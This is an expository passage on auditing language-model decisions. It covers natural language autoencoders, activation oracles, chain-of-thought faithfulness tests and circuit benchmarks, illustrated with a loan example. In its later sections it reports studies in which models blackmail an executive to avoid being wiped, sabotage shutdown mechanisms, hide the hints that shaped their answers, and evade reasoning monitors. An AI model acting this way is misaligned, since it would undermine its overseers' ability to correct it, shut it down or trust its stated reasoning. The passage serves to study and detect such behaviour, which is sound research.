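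A short label describes one feature, but an activation may contain hundreds of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to describe a whole activation in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried information about the original.

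The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer it has to imitate. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to describe an activation. A program inserts that activation into the prompt in place of one token's usual list of numbers. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in this form.

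The developers therefore give both models a warm start by training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads passages that break off at random points and summarises what a language model might be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude sees only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about the activation.

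Next comes reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, the reconstructor produces an activation ĥ from z, and training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser gets a higher reward when this error is smaller. A penalty for moving too far from its earlier style helps to keep the text readable. The developers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

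where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.50 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula does not reward true descriptions, or even readable ones, so the two models could in principle develop a secret code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it didn't depend much on the exact wording.

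### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

The team edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then changed the model's activation at the line break:

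h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When it was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The team had put "mouse" into the description, so the edit may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the number of odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. This is better evidence that the description captured a reason for the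 answer, but the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the set-up, and the team could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

Each experiment supports one idea in a description, such as the planned rhyme, and leaves the description's other claims untested.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often confabulate, meaning that they produce fluent descriptions containing false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations against the text the model was processing:

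| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about Korean historical records | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a particular king | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text, but some had no basis in it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the couplet, where a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

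The developers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give little weight to individual details. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, because recurring claims are more often true. They also check claims about the text against the text, and try to confirm important findings by another method. Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to identify which claims are true.

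In the loan case, "assessment of financial risk" would be a promising lead if it appeared at twenty tokens. An auditor could read the application and reject the claim that the applicant had defaulted on a mortgage. But if a description mentioned doubts about the applicant's honesty, the auditor would have no text to check it against. The percentages in the table cover only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown.

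NLAs have nonetheless led researchers to real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, even before the message mentioned vodka. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. NLAs have also helped AI agents discover a hidden motive that researchers had planted in a model.

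Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions. Even so, a separate model that read only the descriptions could pick the passage's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Confabulation increased as reconstruction improved in three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, but stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's NLAs for Claude.

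### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows how inaccurate a description can be while still allowing the internal state to be reconstructed from it. Researchers trained two NLAs that differed only in their warm start. Claude wrote its usual guesses for one and deliberately false descriptions for the other.

| | Normal start | False start |
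|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text. The NLA with the false start ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of the normal NLA's claims that were plausible, which had been 21% after the warm start.

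Reinforcement learning can remove what an NLA learned in the warm start. In another version, every starting description ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage, and this sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was always the same, so it did not help distinguish one activation from another. A false claim that varies with the text can help, however. If the verbaliser writes "mortgage default" whenever an application mentions a missed payment, the reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase into the right activation.

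The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The experiment covered one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produces far more true claims, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. The 99.3% error rate therefore does not apply to NLAs in general. But this case shows that a high FVE does not guarantee true descriptions, and an auditor should not offer a high FVE as evidence for a particular claim.

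Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. If the verbaliser swapped the words "debt" and "income" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, reconstruction scores would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead a loan officer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify an activation while wrongly describing what it does.

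Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA to test how much each contributed to reconstruction. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims had a detectable effect. The test misses many real effects, so the true share is probably higher, but the gist of a description seems to matter much more than its details.

Denamganaï also tested whether a language model could use the NLA descriptions to pick the true account of a conversation from nine candidates. The other eight each contained one or two false claims. A score of 0% means the reader did no better than with a description from some other conversation, and 100% means it ranked the true account first every time. With the NLA descriptions, it scored 12% for one of the models studied and about 25% for another. When it read the conversation instead, it scored 92% to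 100%.

An auditor can read the loan application, so it matters more whether NLAs reveal things that the application does not. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, comparing the model's answers with those it gave without the hint. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. If the same is true of loan decisions, an NLA could omit a postcode that had changed the outcome.

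Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true, checkable ones at the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training had made the descriptions vague. But none of their changes made the NLAs much better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's classifier suggests that activations sometimes do contain this information but the description omits it, although the two studies used different models and hints.

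Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. A loan model might similarly represent an applicant's native language without mentioning it. If an NLA revealed this, the auditor would have good reason to test whether that representation affected the decision.

### Oracles, lenses and probes

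An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor could ask one whether the loan model represented the applicant as dishonest, but the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles confidently invented explanations. An auditor should therefore ask each question in several ways and add questions with false premises, such as one about a bankruptcy that never happened.

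Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn of another problem, text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the text from the activation and then draw its own conclusions, so a correct answer may reveal nothing about the original model's reasoning. To check for this, auditors can compare the oracle with a model that reads only the text. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle flagged two of the three errors in one answer about a film. Asking the original model about its own accuracy worked about as well.

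*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison using an AI agent, which predicted how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour with the help of oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders. Bazzani and Mossing report that the agent predicted no better with these tools than by reading the transcript alone. The agent was not allowed to intervene on the model's activations, so the result is not evidence against methods that do.

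The Jacobian lens, the tool described earlier that averages the later effects of small changes to an activation, produces a ranked list of tokens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives the formula for this average, where h_ℓ is an activation at layer ℓ and h_final is a final activation at the same or a later position:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by J, then converts the result into token probabilities the same way the model converts the output of its last layer. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B had to describe a match without naming the sport. While the model was writing about a boot striking a "sphere", the lens gave the name of the sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens, an older method that skips the multiplication by J, showed only fragments of punctuation.

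Because J is an average over many prompts, it may be a poor approximation for a particular loan application. The lens also ranks single tokens, so it has no entry for a phrase such as "missed payment". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to phrases and checks that the ranking changes when researchers swap in an activation from another text. Word lists also need controls. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds up the probabilities of words related to testing and does the same for a control list. An auditor looking for "risk" should choose the words before seeing the results, then compare their results with those for ordinary financial words and those for applicants who got loans.

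A probe outputs only a score, so it avoids invented stories. But even if it passes the earlier comparison with untrained models, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model used it.

Dingeto found that probes also go out of date, falling to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further model training. The model still contained the information, and a simple mapping between the old and new activations restored the probes. A bank that updates its loan model would therefore have to recalibrate its probes and keep the old version for anyone investigating an earlier refusal.

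## The model's stated reasons, and reruns with changed evidence

An auditor can learn a good deal about a loan refusal without examining the model's internals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which the auditor can read. The auditor can also run the model again, on the same application or a changed one, and count how often it refuses. Both methods usually take less work than tracing a circuit, so a mechanistic account has to add information they don't provide.

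The text a model writes before it answers is its chain of thought. Suppose the loan model writes that the applicant's debt is 60% of income and that there is a missed payment, and then refuses the loan. The text may be a rationalisation, if the model was already certain to refuse before it wrote a word. It may be incomplete, if the applicant's postcode also influenced the refusal. Or the refusal may depend on the text, since the model produces each token from everything before it, including its own reasoning. A chain of thought can influence the answer and still leave out the postcode, so the auditor has to test both whether the text affected the answer and whether it omitted anything that did.

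### Planting a hint

Researchers test for omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, its chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried this with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Even when reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

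Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. A written hint changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. A second grading method searched for keywords first and asked a panel of three models about the remaining cases:

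| What the hint claimed | Sonnet's rate | Second method's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

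The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. A keyword search would count a chain of thought that mentions the professor but gives other reasons for the answer, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

Results also vary between studies. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain why Young's rate was higher than Chen and colleagues'. Comparisons within one study are more informative. Chua and Evans found a rate of only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, so training models to reason seems to make them acknowledge hints more often.

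Much of this information is missing from the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, although a model that has to pick one of four options may not need to repeat its reasoning. Either way, a bank that stored only the final answers would lose most of the evidence.

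Some of the switches would have happened without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Let P₁ be the probability of the hinted decision with the hint and P₀ the probability without it. Let m be the share of hinted decisions that a monitor, after reading the chain of thought, attributes to the hint. Then

score = min( m ÷ [(P₁ − P₀) / P₁], 1 )

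Suppose a note from the branch manager raises the probability of refusal from 20% to 80%. The note accounts for 75% of the refusals (0.6 / 0.8). A monitor that attributes 60% of the refusals to the note scores 80% (0.60 / 0.75). The score doesn't identify which refusals the note caused, so it is little help in judging a single disputed case.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model needs its chain of thought by removing or altering it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests that Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. They asked for an answer without the reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the model still refuses the loan when filler replaces its reasoning, it did not need the reasoning to refuse. The results varied between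 models and tasks.

Some evidence suggests that rationalisation is common. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which models decided on their answers before writing the reasoning, and another in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. But an unchanged answer in a rerun doesn't prove that the original reasoning had no influence. The model may have a second route to the same answer that it uses only when the first is blocked, as happens with backup parts inside a model.

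An auditor can also test the stated reasons by changing the facts they mention. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes such a test. If the loan model wrote that the missed payment was decisive, the auditor would delete it from the application and check whether the model now approved the loan. If the model still refused, the stated reason would be wrong. An approval would confirm that the payment mattered, but the postcode could have mattered too.

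### Resampling a chain of thought

The simplest rerun repeats the whole decision. If the model refuses the loan in 80 of 100 runs, the estimated probability of refusal is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. To study one part of the reasoning, the auditor can use resampling, which means keeping only the text up to a chosen sentence and having the model continue from there many times.

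Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure the importance of single sentences. They generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, where the model could write something else. Sometimes the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is then

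Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, p(a) is the probability of an answer without the sentence, and q(a) is its probability with the sentence. If the loan model refuses 50% of the time without a sentence and 80% of the time with it, the importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0.

They studied 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems by a 14-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for 20, four for each of the five digits, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary. In its 13th sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal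 first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, did not detect the importance of this sentence because the model had planned the conversion but not yet done it.

The average solution had 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence 100 times would take about 14,400 continuations. A bank could run that many for a disputed refusal but not for every applicant. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce the answer.

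### When a stated motive makes little difference

Models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which can hide its effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep deleting an idea until it stops coming back, and measure its effect in continuations where it never reappears.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads that an executive will wipe it that afternoon, and also that the executive is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to get rid of, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points when two answers are about equally likely. Sentences that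 planned the blackmail mattered more, although a reader would naturally conclude from the chains of thought that self-preservation had caused it.

Macar and colleagues call this suggestive, because a model could represent self-preservation internally even if the sentences about it have little effect. It is still good evidence against taking the stated motive at face value.

The team also found that edits written by researchers can be misleading. When they inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the chains of thought, the rate of blackmail changed only slightly. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced when resampled from the same point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit their earlier reasoning. An auditor who inserts "the missed payment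 was a bank error" by hand and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning was irrelevant.

Another of their experiments shows how a chain of thought can influence an answer without mentioning what shaped the reasoning. They found 40 questions where a professor's hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the first sentence of this reasoning, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time.

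The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as Macar and colleagues added sentences of the model's reasoning. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, an effect they call "nudged reasoning". For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint. If a postcode affects a loan model in the same way, an auditor may not find a false sentence in its reasoning. Hiring models also almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender when it affects their decisions.

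### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Reruns can also test rival explanations of a model's behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. They might have had a drive to survive or been trying to follow the instruction to finish the problems.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). The model had to request problems one at a time and submit its answers at the end. With the third problem came a warning that the next request would shut the model down. The team ran 1,000 episodes under each of five conditions and counted how often the model complied by immediately making that request:

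| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted attempts to submit early or save results as failures to comply, along with sabotage, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of episodes.

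The team got its hypothesis from the chains of thought. When the model failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The team tested the hypothesis by making the instructions clearer. With these instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, in 500 episodes each.

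Palisade's own attempts were less successful. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't always end it. Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, and found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important instructions. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own.

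One reader objected that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Its compliance would then not show that the motive was absent. This is a fair objection to the third and fourth conditions. The fifth is better evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, because the model complied without the clearer instruction once it had no task left to finish. The team concludes only that this environment provides little evidence of such a drive.

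Another reader suggested checking whether the models' activations moved towards an "avoid shutdown" direction under some prompts. This could reveal a motive that a model represented but did not act on, which reruns would not show if the model complied every time.

### Rerunning an agent

A loan application is a piece of text, so a bank can easily run it through the model again. A software agent changes files, websites and other programs, so an investigator has to restore these before rerunning one of its decisions. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests explanations of agents' failures in this way. Each explanation has to name one step and a better action to take there. A program resets the environment to just before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue. It repeats this several times, and the explanation's score is the share of runs in which the agent completes its task.

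Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should also measure whether a restored environment behaves like the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. A fixed program chose the actions in this experiment, and the final outcome never changed, so it is unclear how much such errors would affect an investigation of a real agent.

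An investigator must also keep the transcript and the environment consistent. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing the deletion from the transcript without restoring the file would test a situation that never arose.

Even an accurate restoration may not allow a clean comparison. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied a web agent that sometimes tried to use page elements that did not exist. Removing an element that the agent had correctly chosen caused this error in only 38% of cases, and the run took a different course within one step. The divergence is also a problem for activation patching, a mechanistic method that needs two closely matched runs. Investigators have nonetheless resampled transcripts from real incidents in 2026 involving Claude models.

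### Whether internal evidence is necessary

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying simple methods first, including reading the chain of thought. The same team's shutdown inquiry supports this advice, because a few changes of wording settled most of the question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. Macar and colleagues give a reason to expect this on complex problems, where a model may have to write down intermediate conclusions because it cannot do all the computation in one pass through its layers.

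That reason becomes weaker as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 do more in a single pass. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when researchers instructed them to, and concluded that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. New designs such as DiffusionGemma, which refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token after another, may add to the problem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found the model about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, but its researchers suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text does not reveal. Developers can partly protect the chain of thought, and OpenAI aims to do so by avoiding strong training pressure on it.

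Reruns with a changed application do not have this weakness, because a bank can vary the debt or the postcode even if the model writes only "refuse". Most loan applicants want to know what would have changed the decision, and for them such reruns are probably enough, though the reruns do not show how the model used the debt.

The case for internal evidence is stronger when an agent has done something harmful, its reasons are not in the transcript, and no one can restore the environment in which it acted. It is also stronger when the relevant change is hard to make from outside the model, as it was when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic could in principle have rerun the tests in more realistic settings instead of changing the model's activations, but Google DeepMind's team considers it very difficult to make tests realistic enough.

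## Tests against known answers

Nobody knows how an ordinary language model reached a particular decision, so an auditor who explains a loan refusal has no known answer to check the explanation against. Researchers can test a method properly only on a model whose workings or motives they built in themselves. Some build a circuit into a small model and see whether a method recovers it, while others train a hidden motive into a larger model and see whether an auditor finds it.

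### Models with a built-in circuit

The surest way to know a model's mechanism is to write that mechanism yourself. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the program has a known location in the model. But these weights differ greatly from those that training produces, so an explanation method could do well on a compiled model and still fail on a trained one.

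*InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers that are somewhat more realistic. Its developers chose a circuit for each model and trained the model to use it. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the model if swaps inside the circuit failed to have the intended effect or swaps outside it had any effect. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, was much better at finding the true circuits than an older method that learns which parts to switch off. It did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients. The developers argue that a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on the most advanced ones. Success is much weaker evidence that a method will work on advanced models, because the test models are so small.

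Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a similar model to complete the sentences about Mary and John with a known circuit. Each method under test ranked all the model's connections by importance. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5:

| Method | Score |
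|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 |
| Plain attribution patching, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 |
| A learned mask over the connections | 0.74 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

If 1,000 connections lie outside the circuit, a score of 0.81 means about 190 of them rank above a typical connection inside it. An auditor who listed the top connections as the reason for a refusal would probably include some that the model did not use.

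The score for exact patching is surprising because the methods at the top of the table only estimate what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection separately, which can poorly predict the effect of changing several together. The result comes from one model and one task, which is too little evidence to conclude that exact patching is generally worse than guessing.

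### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of this benchmark, known as MIB, uses four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, whose true circuits nobody knows. In its circuit track, methods rank a model's parts or connections by their importance for a task, such as arithmetic or school science questions. The organisers keep the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and replace everything else with values from a contrasting input. For each circuit C they calculate

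f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the lead of the right answer in raw scores, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. Suppose the loan model's lead for "refuse" is 1.39, and −1.61 when every part takes its value from an approved neighbour's application. A circuit with a lead of 0.79 scores 2.40 / 3.00, or 0.8. A circuit with a lead of 4.39 scores 2, because it favours refusal much more strongly than the model does.

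Two measures summarise f across all circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. Circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything a model does, including the parts that work against its answer. It is therefore the more relevant measure for a disputed decision.

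Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Its CMD was at most 0.04 on the sentences about two names and close to 0 on arithmetic, but 0.22 on the harder science questions. Random rankings scored about 0.7. These figures make the methods look better than they are, because half of each score comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model's connections, which are too large for anyone to read.

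Later entries improved on these scores, but none was clearly the best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit methods from three teams. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the highest CPR. Another team discarded connections that helped the right answer in some samples and hurt it in others. This gave very good CMD on most tasks, but for Llama on the simple multiple-choice questions it gave 0.45, worse than the 0.09 a baseline had scored. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the RelP method had the best CMD on three of Llama's five tasks and the second best on the other two.

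The method in Arora, Acharya and colleagues' *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) currently leads the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, a program picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-ranked parts, blends the others towards their values on a contrasting input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. A perfect copy of the model would score far below 5.6, and Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large circuits.

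Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that most of the leader's advantage in CPR comes from overshooting the model. Their own method, JuntaLearner, came closer to the model's behaviour on the public test data but had a lower CPR. It also did better on a measure of how much performance the model loses when researchers replace the circuit itself. This may be because the leader is trained to find which parts to keep, while JuntaLearner is trained to find which parts do the most damage when replaced. Each method does well on the measure that resembles its training, so a bank should choose the measure before the method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, also reports several measures separately because they need not agree.

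Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show how a ranking can put backup parts first. In GPT-2 small, replacing the name movers, the heads that normally copy the right name, reduced the lead by only 0.14, while replacing their backups reduced it by 0.74. When the team also held some of the later parts at their original values, so that they could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. An auditor who used the simpler test would have named the wrong heads as the main cause. (JuntaLearner's default settings hold nothing fixed and rely instead on replacing many parts together.)

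No entry in the 2025 shared task has a score on the model with the built-in circuit. The entries' gains show that circuits now reproduce a model's answers better, but this is weaker evidence than recovering a circuit known to be correct.

### Finding a variable inside a model

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in addition. A program that adds the way children learn to would carry a 1 for 17 + 25 and nothing for 30 + 47. If a method has found where a model stores the carry, copying the model's state there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

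Methods that learned directions from the expected results of such swaps did best. In Llama, the leading method was distributed alignment search. Averaged over layers, its swaps produced the expected output 94% of the time for the answer to a multiple-choice question, but only 54% of the time for the carry. At the best layer for the carry, the rate was 65%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain numbers in the activation.

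A low score is hard to interpret without a known answer. If a method doesn't find the carry in an addition, it may have missed it, or the model may not have one. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without one. High scores can also mislead. In the shared task, methods that added non-linear steps raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but didn't improve the result for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that these flexible methods may find variables that the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown.

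### Reproducing a model's mistakes

Researchers can see which mistakes an ordinary model makes, and a good account of how it decides should lead to the same mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about two names. With average activations as replacements, four circuits, including Wang and colleagues' original, gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Even circuits selected for matching the model's output probabilities had this problem.

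These circuits are a better description of how to do the task than of how GPT-2 does it. A rule that always named the right person would match all of the model's correct answers and none of its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced many of the mistakes by restoring attention heads that the original circuit had left out. They added 63 head-position combinations and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of those mistakes and the larger one 169, while agreement on the right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads did not work as well, so the omitted heads did influence the model's choice.

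The gap was smaller on some of MIB's tasks, partly because models tend to make mistakes when two answers have similar scores. For Llama on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones. Among right answers where the scores were as close as they were for the wrong ones, it reproduced only 46.7%. Circuits can therefore be unreliable on close decisions, whether or not the model got them right. People are more likely to dispute a loan decision that was close or mistaken, so a circuit's score on typical cases may be a poor measure of its reliability in cases that reach a court.

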